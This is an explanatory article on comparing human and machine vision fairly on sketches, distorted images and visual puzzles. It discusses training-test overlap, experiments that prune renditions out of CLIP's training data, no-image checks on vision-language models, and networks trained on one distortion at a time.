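# Comparing people and machines fairly on unusual images and visual puzzles

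## What a machine's failure on an unusual image could mean

To compare human and machine vision, researchers show people and image-recognition systems the same pictures and score their answers. The best systems have matched or beaten people on clear photographs for years, so researchers have turned to stranger images. Some tests involve naming the object in a sketch, a painting or a badly distorted photograph, while others involve working out the rule behind a few pictures. Many systems do much worse than people on these tests, and commentators often take a low score to mean that the system lacks an ability.

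But people and machines come to the test with different experience. A person has spent years looking at the world and at pictures of it, while a machine has been trained on whatever its makers collected, which may include synthetic data (images produced by a program or another model). Until someone measures or removes that difference, the low score has more than one explanation.

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories from about 1.3 million labelled images in the ImageNet collection, most of them photographs. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the same categories. AlexNet's first answer was right for 12% of them. Blind guessing would give 0.1%, so some of its learning did carry over. But it labelled a drawing of a tricycle, the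 sort of picture a small child can name, as a "safety pin", with 51% confidence. Wang and colleagues think that part of the drawing, probably the frame that holds the seat, resembles a pin.

### Five explanations for one wrong answer

- Missing capability. Networks of AlexNet's design may be unable to recognise an object from its outline, whatever they learn from.
- Missing experience. ImageNet holds few drawings, so AlexNet had little chance to learn what a drawn tricycle has in common with a photographed one.
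- Unequal test conditions. AlexNet had to choose one of 1,000 fixed labels. A person in a naming test can usually type any word.
- Unrepresentative items. Wang and colleagues found their sketches with Google searches and then deleted, by hand, the irrelevant ones and those of similar but different categories. A sketch that puzzled the person doing the cleaning presumably had a poor chance of staying in, which tilts the set towards people.
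- Chance. A single picture can go either way for reasons that have little to do with the system's general ability.

The tricycle illustrates the last of these. Wang and colleagues trained AlexNet for five more passes over the same photographs, with a penalty for relying on small patches of the image. The new version scored 13% on the sketches, one percentage point higher than the original, and labelled the tricycle correctly with 93% confidence. It also got 1,616 other sketches right that the original had missed, but missed 1,098 that the original had got right. An example chosen from those 1,098 could have suggested that the extra training made the model worse.

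Several of the five explanations can be true at once, and a few terms help to distinguish them. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the knowledge or ability it has. Psychologists have long separated the two, and Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should also do so when comparing people with machines. A confound is a second difference between the compared groups that could produce the same result. A person and AlexNet differ in both design and what they have seen, so experience is a confound for any conclusion about design. The tricycle example does not establish a capability gap, which is a difference in what two systems can do that remains when experience and test conditions match.

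### Unusual for which learner?

A system's training distribution is the kinds of images it learned from and how often each kind appeared. An image is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it differs from the training distribution in some stated respect, such as style or distortion. The respect must be stated because an image can be OOD in one respect but not another. For example, a sketch of a tricycle differs from AlexNet's training images in style but not in subject.

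Calling an image out of distribution (OOD) also requires saying which learner it is OOD for. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated how many renditions (drawings, paintings, sketches and other non-photographic depictions) two training collections hold. Their strictest estimates were at least 0.4% of ImageNet, or about 5,000 pictures, and at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a collection gathered from the web, or about 16 million pictures. Sketch tests came to be considered OOD when ImageNet was the usual training set, but the same sketches may be ordinary for a system that learned from the web.

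Newer systems mostly did learn from the web. CLIP, for example, was trained to match web images with their captions. It can process images with a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up from local patches to larger patterns, or with a vision transformer (ViT), which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. AlexNet is also a CNN. Even web training may leave gaps. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) reported that large vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, struggled with hand-drawn sketches. They attributed this mainly to the lack of a large dataset that combines sketches, photographs and written instructions.

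It is hard to say what is OOD for the latest VLMs. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports scores on 24 visual tasks, such as matching shapes, counting points and mentally folding paper, each with an in-distribution and an OOD version. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the in-distribution versions and 80.6% on the OOD ones, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. These models did the tasks "zero-shot", without first training on them, so the split describes the benchmark rather than the models' own training data. GPT-6 Astra's drop of 12 points may therefore reflect harder questions as much as less familiar images.

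"Out of distribution" has no settled meaning for people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a finite, controlled training distribution for a human being, and it uses difficulty instead. Its score is the drop in people's accuracy from clean to distorted images, measured on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, divided by the spread of accuracies on the clean images. This usefully puts blur and noise on one scale, but it measures how hard an image is, and hard images need not be new, just as fog is difficult even for drivers who have often driven in it.

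The sketch test is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, *p*(*x*), differs between training and test, but the probability of each label *y* given an image, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, the correct label for a drawing of a tricycle is still "tricycle". However, a learner that has seen almost no drawings may not have enough evidence to label them correctly. Wang and colleagues note that the general problem has no solution without some assumption about how the training and test images are related.

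In rule-finding tests, drawing style matters less than practice in comparing shapes, which people have had plenty of. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, for example, consists of 23 problems, each with two groups of pictures made of simple shapes. The task is to sort new pictures by the rule that separates the groups, which may be that one shape lies inside another or that two shapes are identical. The right group for a picture therefore depends on the puzzle as well as the picture. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, argue that comparing people with a network on such tests is unfair when the network gets only a thousand or so examples, because the human visual system has had a lifetime of visual reasoning.

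### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a person and a machine name objects in photographs and sketches. An experimenter then trains a second machine of the same design on other kinds of drawings as well, such as cartoons and clip art, but not on sketches. The scores below are invented.

| | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 97% | 94% |
| Machine trained on photographs | 95% | 40% |
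| Copy trained on other kinds of drawing | not measured | 85% |

On photographs the person leads the machine by 2 points. On sketches the person scores 94% and the machine 40%, a gap of 54 points. The copy scores 85%, so experience closed 85 − 40 = 45 of those points, or 83% of the gap, and left 9. Without the copy's score, an experimenter might conclude that such machines cannot recognise drawings.

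A missing capability is only one possible explanation for those 9 points. Cartoons are not sketches, and the person may have seen many sketches. The person may also have had a freer choice of answers, or whoever chose the sketches may have kept the ones that people find clear. Two of the points may have nothing to do with sketches, since the original machine was already 2 points behind on photographs. Training on drawings can change the score on photographs, so a careful experimenter would fill in the empty cell of the table. The gap could also be due to chance. If the test had 42 sketches and the two scores were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 9-point difference would be about 13 points either way, so there might be no real gap. With 1,000 sketches, the margin would be about 3 points, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for most of the gap.

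The 45-point difference can be attributed to the kind of training only if nothing else changed. If one copy also saw twice as many images in total, the amount of training could explain some or all of the difference.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran a real experiment much like this one. They trained versions of CLIP on datasets of similar size but with different mixtures of images. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% when the training images were almost all natural. It rose to 30.1% when the mixture included paintings, clip art, infographics and quick doodles, and to 44.3% when it also included sketches of the tested categories. The other image types therefore added about 11 points, and sketches about 14 more. Compared with these results, the invented copy did remarkably well without sketches, and its last 9 points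 could easily be due to experience that only sketches supply.

The best real counterpart that includes people is *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022). It used 42 objects, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a much rougher sketch. People named 97% of the photographs, 96% of the line drawings and 90% of the rough sketches. VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, named 79%, 14% and 2%. The last two scores, about six pictures and one picture, were not significantly different statistically. Singer and colleagues then fine-tuned the network by training its later layers further on sketches that Wang and colleagues had collected. Its scores became 86%, 79% and 21%. The human lead fell from 82 points to 17 on line drawings, but only from 88 to 69 on rough sketches.

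Singer and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining failure. The sketches used for fine-tuning are mostly detailed, so they may have prepared the network for the line drawings but not for the rough ones. Or very simplified pictures may require a mechanism that standard CNNs lack, such as a way of processing the shape of the whole object. Their data do not show whether the network lacks experience or capability.

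We cannot simply attribute every difference between people and machines to experience, because people may need very little of it. Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, describe a boy whose parents taught him the names of toys and other solid objects but tried to keep pictures away from him and never named one in his hearing. At 19 months he was shown 21 pictures, usually seeing a line drawing before a photograph of the same thing. He named enough of the drawings, including a car, a shoe and a key, for two judges to identify the objects from recordings of his voice alone. He was only one child, and he had glimpsed billboards, a print on a wall and a few picture books, but he had seen far fewer pictures than the 50,000 labelled sketches that VGG-16 received. Practice or general development seems to help later. Long, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel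 developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings*, found that children between 2 and 10 get better with age at recognising one another's drawings. If people can go from solid objects to outlines with so little help and a network cannot, they learn differently, and that difference may itself be a capability gap. Showing this would require giving the network experience comparable to the boy's 19 months of seeing and handling real things, which a collection of still photographs does not provide.

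### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the disagreement over such results comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether this system does the task now, whether a system with the same design could learn it, and whether the system works the way people do.

The first question is about performance, and differences in training do not change the answer. In the invented example, the original machine gets 40% of sketches right. That makes it a poor choice for sorting a museum's sketches, whatever the reason for its failures.

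Differences in training can overturn a conclusion about whether a design could learn a task. VGG-16's 14% on line drawings looked like a limit of CNNs until fine-tuning brought the same network to 79%. One success is enough to show that a design can learn a task, but a failure may only reflect the wrong training. Recent failures are therefore hard to interpret. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, asked whether CNNs and ViTs place a photograph closest to the matching drawing when the drawing consists of a few circles, triangles and lines. The best network ranked the right drawing 2.2 out of 24 on average, where 1 would be perfect. (They assumed that people would match perfectly, on the ground that people recognise all the drawings immediately.) Training method and the size of the training set both predicted a network's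 score, and the choice between CNN and ViT explained nothing further. But method and size tend to go together in existing models, which makes their effects hard to separate, and nobody yet knows how much either design would improve with better training.

The hardest of the three questions is whether a machine works the way people do, because neither failure nor success settles it. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors on distorted images resembled one another more closely than any model's errors resembled people's. This could be because the models have a different way of seeing, or because people share far more visual experience with each other than with any network.

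A high score can be as misleading as a failure. Funke and colleagues trained a CNN to tell closed outlines from open ones among distracting line fragments, and it scored 99.95%, compared with 88% for people. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on some new versions of the pictures, for instance when the lines changed colour or thickness. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, scored close to 90% on the original task, so the task didn't require following the whole outline. The loose end of a short line was often enough to show that an outline was open.

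## Measuring and removing overlap between training and test images

To check whether a sketch is new to a model, researchers need the model's training images. Many companies keep theirs private, but the open version of CLIP was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Researchers can search that collection for images that resemble the test images, remove them, retrain CLIP and measure how much worse it does on the test.

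Training-test overlap means the training data include images that resemble the test images. The overlap is sample contamination when the training data include copies or near copies of particular test images, and domain contamination when they include other images of the same kind. If a test contains a drawing of a tricycle, for example, the same drawing in the training data is sample contamination, while someone else's drawing of a teapot is domain contamination.

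### Finding the closest training image

Comparing 50,000 test sketches with 400 million images means checking about 20 trillion pairs, so a program has to do it. The method of Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, has three steps:

1. Turn each image into a vector. A trained network (here a version of CLIP) takes in the image and puts out a list of numbers, its embedding. Images with similar content and style tend to get similar lists.
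2. Take the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*: *s*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. Give each test image *t* the highest similarity it has to any image *x* in the training collection *D*: *s*(*t*, *D*) = max *s*(*t*, *x*) over all *x* in *D*. This is its nearest-neighbour similarity.

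Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a test sketch has the vector (3, 4) and the only two training images have (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The first cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 and the second is (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60, so the sketch's nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.96. This score depends only on the closest training image, so a sketch with one close match scores the same as a sketch with ten thousand equally close ones.

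Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2023 study applied this to ImageNet-Sketch, the 50,889 sketches that Wang and colleagues collected. It counted a training image as a near duplicate if it lay within a distance of 0.05 of a test image. Of the sketches, 1,553 (3.1%) had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 18 (0.04%) had one in ImageNet. The pattern was reversed for ordinary photographs, as 2.7% of ImageNet's validation images had a near duplicate in ImageNet's own training set, compared with 0.14% in LAION-400M. Models trained on LAION-400M therefore have a small advantage on the sketches, while models trained on ImageNet have a small advantage on ImageNet's validation images.

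CLIP's accuracy rose with the sketches' similarity to the training data. It correctly named 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the training data (a similarity of about 0.38) and up to 69% of those that had duplicates in it.

Only 3.1% of the sketches have a duplicate, so if CLIP's accuracy on those fell from 69% to 35%, its overall accuracy would drop by about one point. Part of that 34-point gap may also exist because the sketches with duplicates are easier. A clear, conventional drawing of a common object probably has many lookalikes on the web, and it would be easy to name even without them.

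To find out what the similar images contribute, the researchers removed some and trained CLIP again. They started from LAION-200M, the half of LAION-400M that remains after deleting near-duplicates, and took out 50, 100 or 150 million images. In some runs they removed the images most similar to the test set, in others the least similar, and in others a random selection. Accuracy on the sketches fell much faster when the most similar images were removed. Removing the 100 million least similar images did not lower accuracy.

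The images that resemble ImageNet's apparently helped because they were relevant to the test, not because they were better pictures for any task. The researchers checked this on two collections of digits, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers). The pattern reversed in several cases, and CLIP read digits better when trained without the images most similar to ImageNet's. But taking out 50 million images removes far more than close matches, so the researchers needed a more precise method.

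### Similarity-gap pruning

The finer tool estimates how well CLIP would do if the sketches were as unfamiliar to it as they are to a network trained on ImageNet. It needs a small training collection (ImageNet), a large one (LAION-200M) and a test set *T*. The "similarity gap" between a training collection *D* and the test set is the list of nearest-neighbour similarities, { *s*(*t*, *D*) for every *t* in *T* }, and not a difference, despite its name. The aim is to keep as much of the large collection as possible while making its list identical to ImageNet's.

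1. Add the small collection to the large one.
2. For each test image, find its nearest-neighbour similarity to the small collection. This is the test image's limit.
3. Compare every image in the large collection with every test image, and delete it if it exceeds the limit of even one of them.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it.

This example applies the procedure to an invented set of seven training images and two test sketches. The small collection consists of the first two photographs.

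| Training image | Similarity to tricycle sketch | Similarity to cat sketch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a tricycle (small collection) | 0.55 | 0.20 | kept, sets the limit for the tricycle |
| Photograph of a cat (small collection) | 0.15 | 0.60 | kept, sets the limit for the cat |
| Near copy of the tricycle sketch | 0.98 | 0.30 | deleted (0.98 > 0.55) |
| Cartoon of a cat | 0.30 | 0.72 | deleted (0.72 > 0.60) |
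| Sketch of a dog | 0.35 | 0.58 | kept |
| Loose painting of a tricycle | 0.50 | 0.25 | kept |
| Photograph of a street | 0.25 | 0.10 | kept |

After pruning, the closest matches to the tricycle and cat sketches have similarities of 0.55 and 0.60, the same as in the small collection. By this measure, the two collections are now equally far from the test images. But the pruned collection still contains a sketch and a painting, while the small one contains no renditions.

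The real version produced these results. The "mixed renditions" are ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other depictions. The photographs are ImageNet's validation images.

| Training images | Removed | Photographs | Sketches | Mixed renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned against the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
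| Pruned against the mixed renditions | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned against six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Pruning against the sketches removed about 164 training images for every test sketch, far more than just near duplicates. CLIP still lost only 5.4 points on sketches and hardly anything on photographs. Among networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on sketches tends to rise with accuracy on photographs, and a network that gets 68.3% of the photographs right would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. The pruned CLIP got 44.8%, about 30 points more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) concluded that close matches do not explain most of CLIP's success, and that CLIP had learned more general features because its training data was large and varied.

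The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is less secure because the pruning matched only the closest image to each sketch, not the number of fairly close ones. After pruning against the sketches, LAION still had about 8.9 million images that, like the dog and the painted tricycle in the invented example, came within 10% of a limit, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. The researchers also pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data.

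### Removing renditions altogether

The 2024 follow-up by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the style itself. This required a domain classifier, a program that sorts images by style regardless of what they show.

One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand, at 750 to 1,000 an hour, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Images that kept fine texture, as photographs do, counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions, and those with elements of both or neither counted as ambiguous. The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and chose the best one for each style.

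They set the classifiers to be strict. On held-out images, 98% of those that a classifier accepted as natural really were natural, and the same held for renditions. As a result, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. This strictness suits the purpose, since leaving out a photograph does little harm but letting in a sketch could spoil the experiment. The filtering produced two new collections, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million. Even a 2% error rate could leave around a million misfiled images in LAION-Natural, so it may still contain renditions that the classifier failed to detect.

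The test sets also needed cleaning. The team checked 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch images by hand and found that 49 were natural images and 14 were ambiguous. A model could classify some of these correctly without any knowledge of drawings.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The scores below are averages over five cleaned sets of photographs and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

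| Training images (57 million each time) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. More photographs would probably not have helped much. The team repeated the comparison with random samples of 4 million to 57 million images, and at every size, the model trained without renditions had around 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests.

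The second row of the table is the most informative. LAION-Natural lacks both the renditions and the many ambiguous pictures found in a random sample. The swapped set also lacks the ambiguous pictures, but the model trained on it still scored 40.8%, so the renditions made most of the difference. However, the researchers did not control which objects appeared in each style, so some of the gain could come from objects that are common in LAION's drawings but rare in its photographs.

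### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The 2023 experiment took away the pictures most like the test sketches and CLIP lost about a tenth of its accuracy on them. The 2024 experiment took away all detectable renditions and CLIP lost more than half. (The sizes are not strictly comparable, since the test sets and the amounts of training data differ.)

The team ran its domain classifier on the pruned data from 2023 and found that most of the drawings were still there. Pruning against all six test sets had removed 12.4 million images, but the share that were certainly renditions had only fallen from 7.9% to 6.4%, which left more than 11 million of them. The first experiment had therefore removed sample contamination and only the domain contamination closest to the test images, while the second removed nearly all of both. So CLIP needs to have seen drawings in training, though not necessarily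 any close to the particular drawing it is tested on.

The group draws much the same conclusion in its summary of the two studies on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science* page. But it also describes CLIP's accuracy in the first study as "largely independent of visual similarity to training data". That is too strong, because accuracy in that study rose from 35% to 69% as similarity increased.

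CLIP might recognise a drawing of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, which means recognising a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar style. Kempf and colleagues tested it by excluding from the training data all sketches of 15 objects, such as a banana, a lion and a saxophone.

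CLIP's accuracy was 30.1% after training on other kinds of rendition but no sketches. Adding sketches of 330 other objects lowered it to 28.1%. Those objects were all possible answers in the test, but no test picture showed any of them, so CLIP may have wrongly learned that a sketch always shows one of the 330. Using sketches of objects that were not possible answers instead raised accuracy to 36.9%. Training on a style can therefore help a lot or slightly hurt, depending on which objects appear in that style.

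Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation may also be the main reason why CLIP did so well after the 2023 pruning, though they say more work is needed to rule out other factors. One such factor is that the pruning rule deleted sketches only if they were too similar to the test images. A sufficiently unusual sketch of a dog could therefore have stayed in the training data, and the combination of "dog" and "sketch" would then not have been new to CLIP.

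Later work supports the idea that performance on new combinations depends on the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used synthetic images that each showed a pair of things, and measured how much more often than chance each pair had occurred together in CLIP's training captions. This measure had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, which was 18 points higher for pairs that often occurred together than for pairs that rarely did. The variety of the training data also seems to matter. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), networks handled unseen combinations better when the training data included more kinds of thing, even if the number of combinations for each kind stayed the same.

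Retraining takes a lot of computing. The 2024 experiments used about 28 CLIP models and 8,000 hours on high-end graphics chips. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that needs less, which is to make a finished CLIP model forget certain images. The model received extra training on ordinary captioned images, while a second objective pushed it to represent pictures from DomainNet, a collection of photographs and renditions, in the same way as random noise. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a copy that got the extra training without the forgetting. Accuracy on clip art fell from 67.0% to 53.0%. Accuracy on photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, so the method damages more than what the model learned from drawings. A model that has forgotten sketches may also differ from one that was never trained on any.

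### Misleading successes and misleading failures

Overlap between training and test images can make a success look like generalisation. A CLIP model trained on a random sample of the web classifies about 40% of renditions correctly, but the score drops to 17.8% when renditions are removed from the training data. Anyone who still treats these tests as out-of-distribution (OOD) would therefore take the 40% as much stronger evidence than it is that the model can cope with a new style.

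Without overlap between training and test images, a model can seem incapable when it only lacks experience, as VGG-16 did before fine-tuning. If the only CLIP model had been trained on LAION-Natural, its score of 17.8% would look like a limit of the design. But the same design scored 40.8% when trained on a dataset of the same size, with 13 million of the 57 million images replaced.

Doodles are an even clearer case. When Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP on a wide mixture of styles that included doodles, but no doodles of the tested objects, it named 1.7% of the doodles in the test. When the mixture included doodles of the tested objects, it named 51.5%. The design can evidently learn to recognise doodles, but it transfers very poorly from other styles. This weakness may be a real difference from people, but showing that would require a human baseline, and neither Kempf and colleagues nor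 the two studies of pruned data tested people.

These methods can match one machine's experience with another's, but not with a person's. Researchers can avoid this problem by making images that are new to both people and machines, as *LAION-C* (2025) tries to do for models trained on web data.

### When the training data are secret

For most commercial VLMs, outsiders cannot compute a single nearest-neighbour similarity. They can still look for signs of overlap from the outside.

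One way to check for overlap is to compare a model's results on test items published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. The model cannot have trained on items published after that date. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post riddles, ciphers, logic grids and visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a date and an answer that its author accepted. The researchers tested nine models on 255 text-only puzzles, 56 of them posted in May or June 2026.

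All nine models scored lower on the 56 new puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, by between 6 and 24 points. Memorisation of old puzzles may have contributed to this drop, but it does not appear to be the main cause. If it were, the six models that could not have seen the new puzzles should have lost more than the three whose training data run into June 2026 and may include some of them. The six lost about 11 points on average, while the three lost 6, 16 and 24, an average of about 15.

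The new puzzles may be harder than the old ones, either in general or for weaker models. With only 56 new puzzles, the standard error on each drop in score is about 8 points, and only three of the nine drops are more than twice that. Two of those three are for models whose training data extend into the period the new puzzles come from. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of exposure and difficulty. A stronger check would need many more new puzzles, and a human baseline on old and new ones to show whether the difficulty had changed. Models may also have been exposed in training to public sets of visual puzzles such as ARC, which uses coloured grids.

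The other common check is to remove the image. If a model can answer a question about a picture without the picture, then its answer says little about its vision. Sharma and colleagues did this with 100 puzzles that include images:

| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 31.6% |

The images clearly matter, especially for puzzles about patterns, where both models scored 67 points higher with them. But GPT-6.1 Sol's 64.5% isn't a measure of visual reasoning alone, because the model could achieve much of that score from the text. GPT-6.1 Sol leads the other model by 10 points with the images and trails it by 3 or 4 without them, so its advantage seems to come from using the images.

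A model might solve a puzzle without the image because the text contains enough information, because it guessed correctly or because it memorized the answer in training. Sharma and colleagues argue that memorization is not the explanation. Without images, GPT-6.1 Sol did at least as well on the newest puzzles, which it could not have seen in training, as on the oldest (31.6% and 25.5%). This evidence is reasonable but thin, because 31.6% of the newest puzzles is only about six puzzles. For some puzzles, the text is clearly enough. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well on geometry puzzles without the picture as with it, presumably because the text describes the figure.

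Other tests vary enormously on this check:

- In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 57% to 94% of 960 questions correctly with the image and 49% to 60% without it. A model near the bottom of the first range may be getting very little from the pictures.
- In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image but only 5% to 9% without it. These questions do require looking.
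- Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested four leading models on six widely used benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when the images were missing.

The last figure is a ratio that includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions would keep 31% of that accuracy by guessing at random (25 / 80 = 0.31). The baseline is therefore above zero, but 70% to 80% is still far too high for a test of vision.

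Asadi and colleagues also show how this can ruin a comparison with people. They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model used regularities in how the questions were written, while the radiologists read the X-rays, so their scores did not measure the same skill. Training on thousands of similar questions also created an overlap with the test, in wording rather than images.

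Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Models that aren't told the image is missing often describe a picture that isn't there and answer from the description. A researcher who only asks for guesses may therefore miss questions that the model can answer without the image.

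The number of models tested also affects the result. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that for 46% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That total rises with every model added, and nearly half of the questions were multiple choice, which models can get right by guessing. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 gave an empty reply to 79% of the questions when the images were withheld, which lowers the total. *DatBench* (2026) handles lucky guesses better. It ran 27 models without images and removed the questions that too many of them got right, with a higher threshold for multiple-choice questions.

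Even a perfect result on the no-image check cannot rule out that a model memorized the images. A model that saw a puzzle's picture and answer together in training may need the picture to recall the answer. It would then fail without the image and succeed with it, just like a model that worked the puzzle out.

Changing the test items can catch some of these cases. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open VLMs on popular tests and then tried to detect the contamination. Existing detection methods failed or gave inconsistent results. Altering the meaning of test items in a controlled way worked, because the contaminated models did badly on the altered versions. This method checks for sample contamination, where a model has learned the particular test items. A model trained on millions of other sketches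 could pass it easily.

Companies with access to the training data can search it directly, but they need to match both the picture and the question, because the same photograph may appear with a different question and the same wording may appear with thousands of photographs. The procedure in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore normally treats a training example as a leak only if the picture similarity is at least 0.95 and the text similarity is at least 0.8. It still cannot remove what the underlying language model memorised in earlier training.

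### What similarity scores miss

Every similarity score in these studies comes from a trained network, usually CLIP itself. If CLIP gives two similar drawings a low similarity score, the pruning leaves both in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) repeated their measurements of ImageNet with a larger CLIP model and got similar results, with rank correlations from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six test sets, so the choice between those two models matters little. This doesn't rule out blind spots that all CLIP models share, and a person might judge some of the pairs quite differently.

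Similarity scores can also fail to separate collections that researchers treat as different. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined four collections often used as clearly out-of-distribution for ImageNet: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. It used CLIP to compare each image with 25,000 ImageNet photographs, and set a similarity threshold that 95% of other ImageNet photographs would pass. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images from the four collections also passed. One photograph of an igloo was in both Places and ImageNet. The out-of-distribution label was therefore partly wrong, but a nearest-neighbour score is also a crude measure, because it depends on one close match and ignores how the collections differ as a whole.

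Distance from the training images does not always predict failure, either. Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets and scored each one's distance from ImageNet. The score based on images alone had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10). Images that resemble ImageNet's can still belong to categories that ImageNet doesn't distinguish. A score based on the category names predicted accuracy better (−0.61), and the average of the two scores predicted it best (−0.76).

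A domain classifier avoids some of these problems, but it has to separate one style from another, and styles have no sharp boundaries. The 2023 study had raised the question of whether a tattoo counts as a sketch, and whether a small drawing on a mug in a photograph does. In the 2024 study, a tattoo was labelled ambiguous if the hand or back was clearly visible. When two more people labelled 3,000 of that study's images, the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. That is good enough to build a collection of obvious photographs, but not to count "all the sketches" exactly.

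Some test sets have no shared style that could be removed from the training data. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that researchers chose because a network trained on ImageNet misclassified them. The photographs have little else in common, so no classifier could find all the training images like them.

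## Training machines on the unusual images, including synthetic ones

Researchers can also give a machine the experience it lacked, rather than take experience away as the pruning experiments did. Singer and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned VGG-16 on sketches. For a clean comparison, researchers can train two copies of one design for the same length of time, one on ordinary images and one on the kind of unusual image used in the test, keeping the test images out of both training sets. They can then test both copies on those images and on another kind of unusual image that neither copy has seen. If training on unusual images helps only with the kind used in training, the machine has learned something narrower than what people seem to know.

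### Training on one distortion at a time

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people and neural networks on distorted photographs. People in a laboratory saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The twelve experiments produced 82,880 answers in total, though most had only five or six participants. The networks chose from the same 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

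Three networks trained on ImageNet roughly matched people when the colours were changed or removed, and did worse than people on every other distortion. The researchers then trained copies of ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet. They trained one copy on ordinary colour photographs and each of the others on the same photographs with a single kind of distortion. The scores below are for one medium strength of each distortion.

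| Test images | People | Network trained on photographs | Network trained on this distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 88.5% | 96.7% | – |
| Very low contrast | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Only fine detail kept | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Phase noise | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
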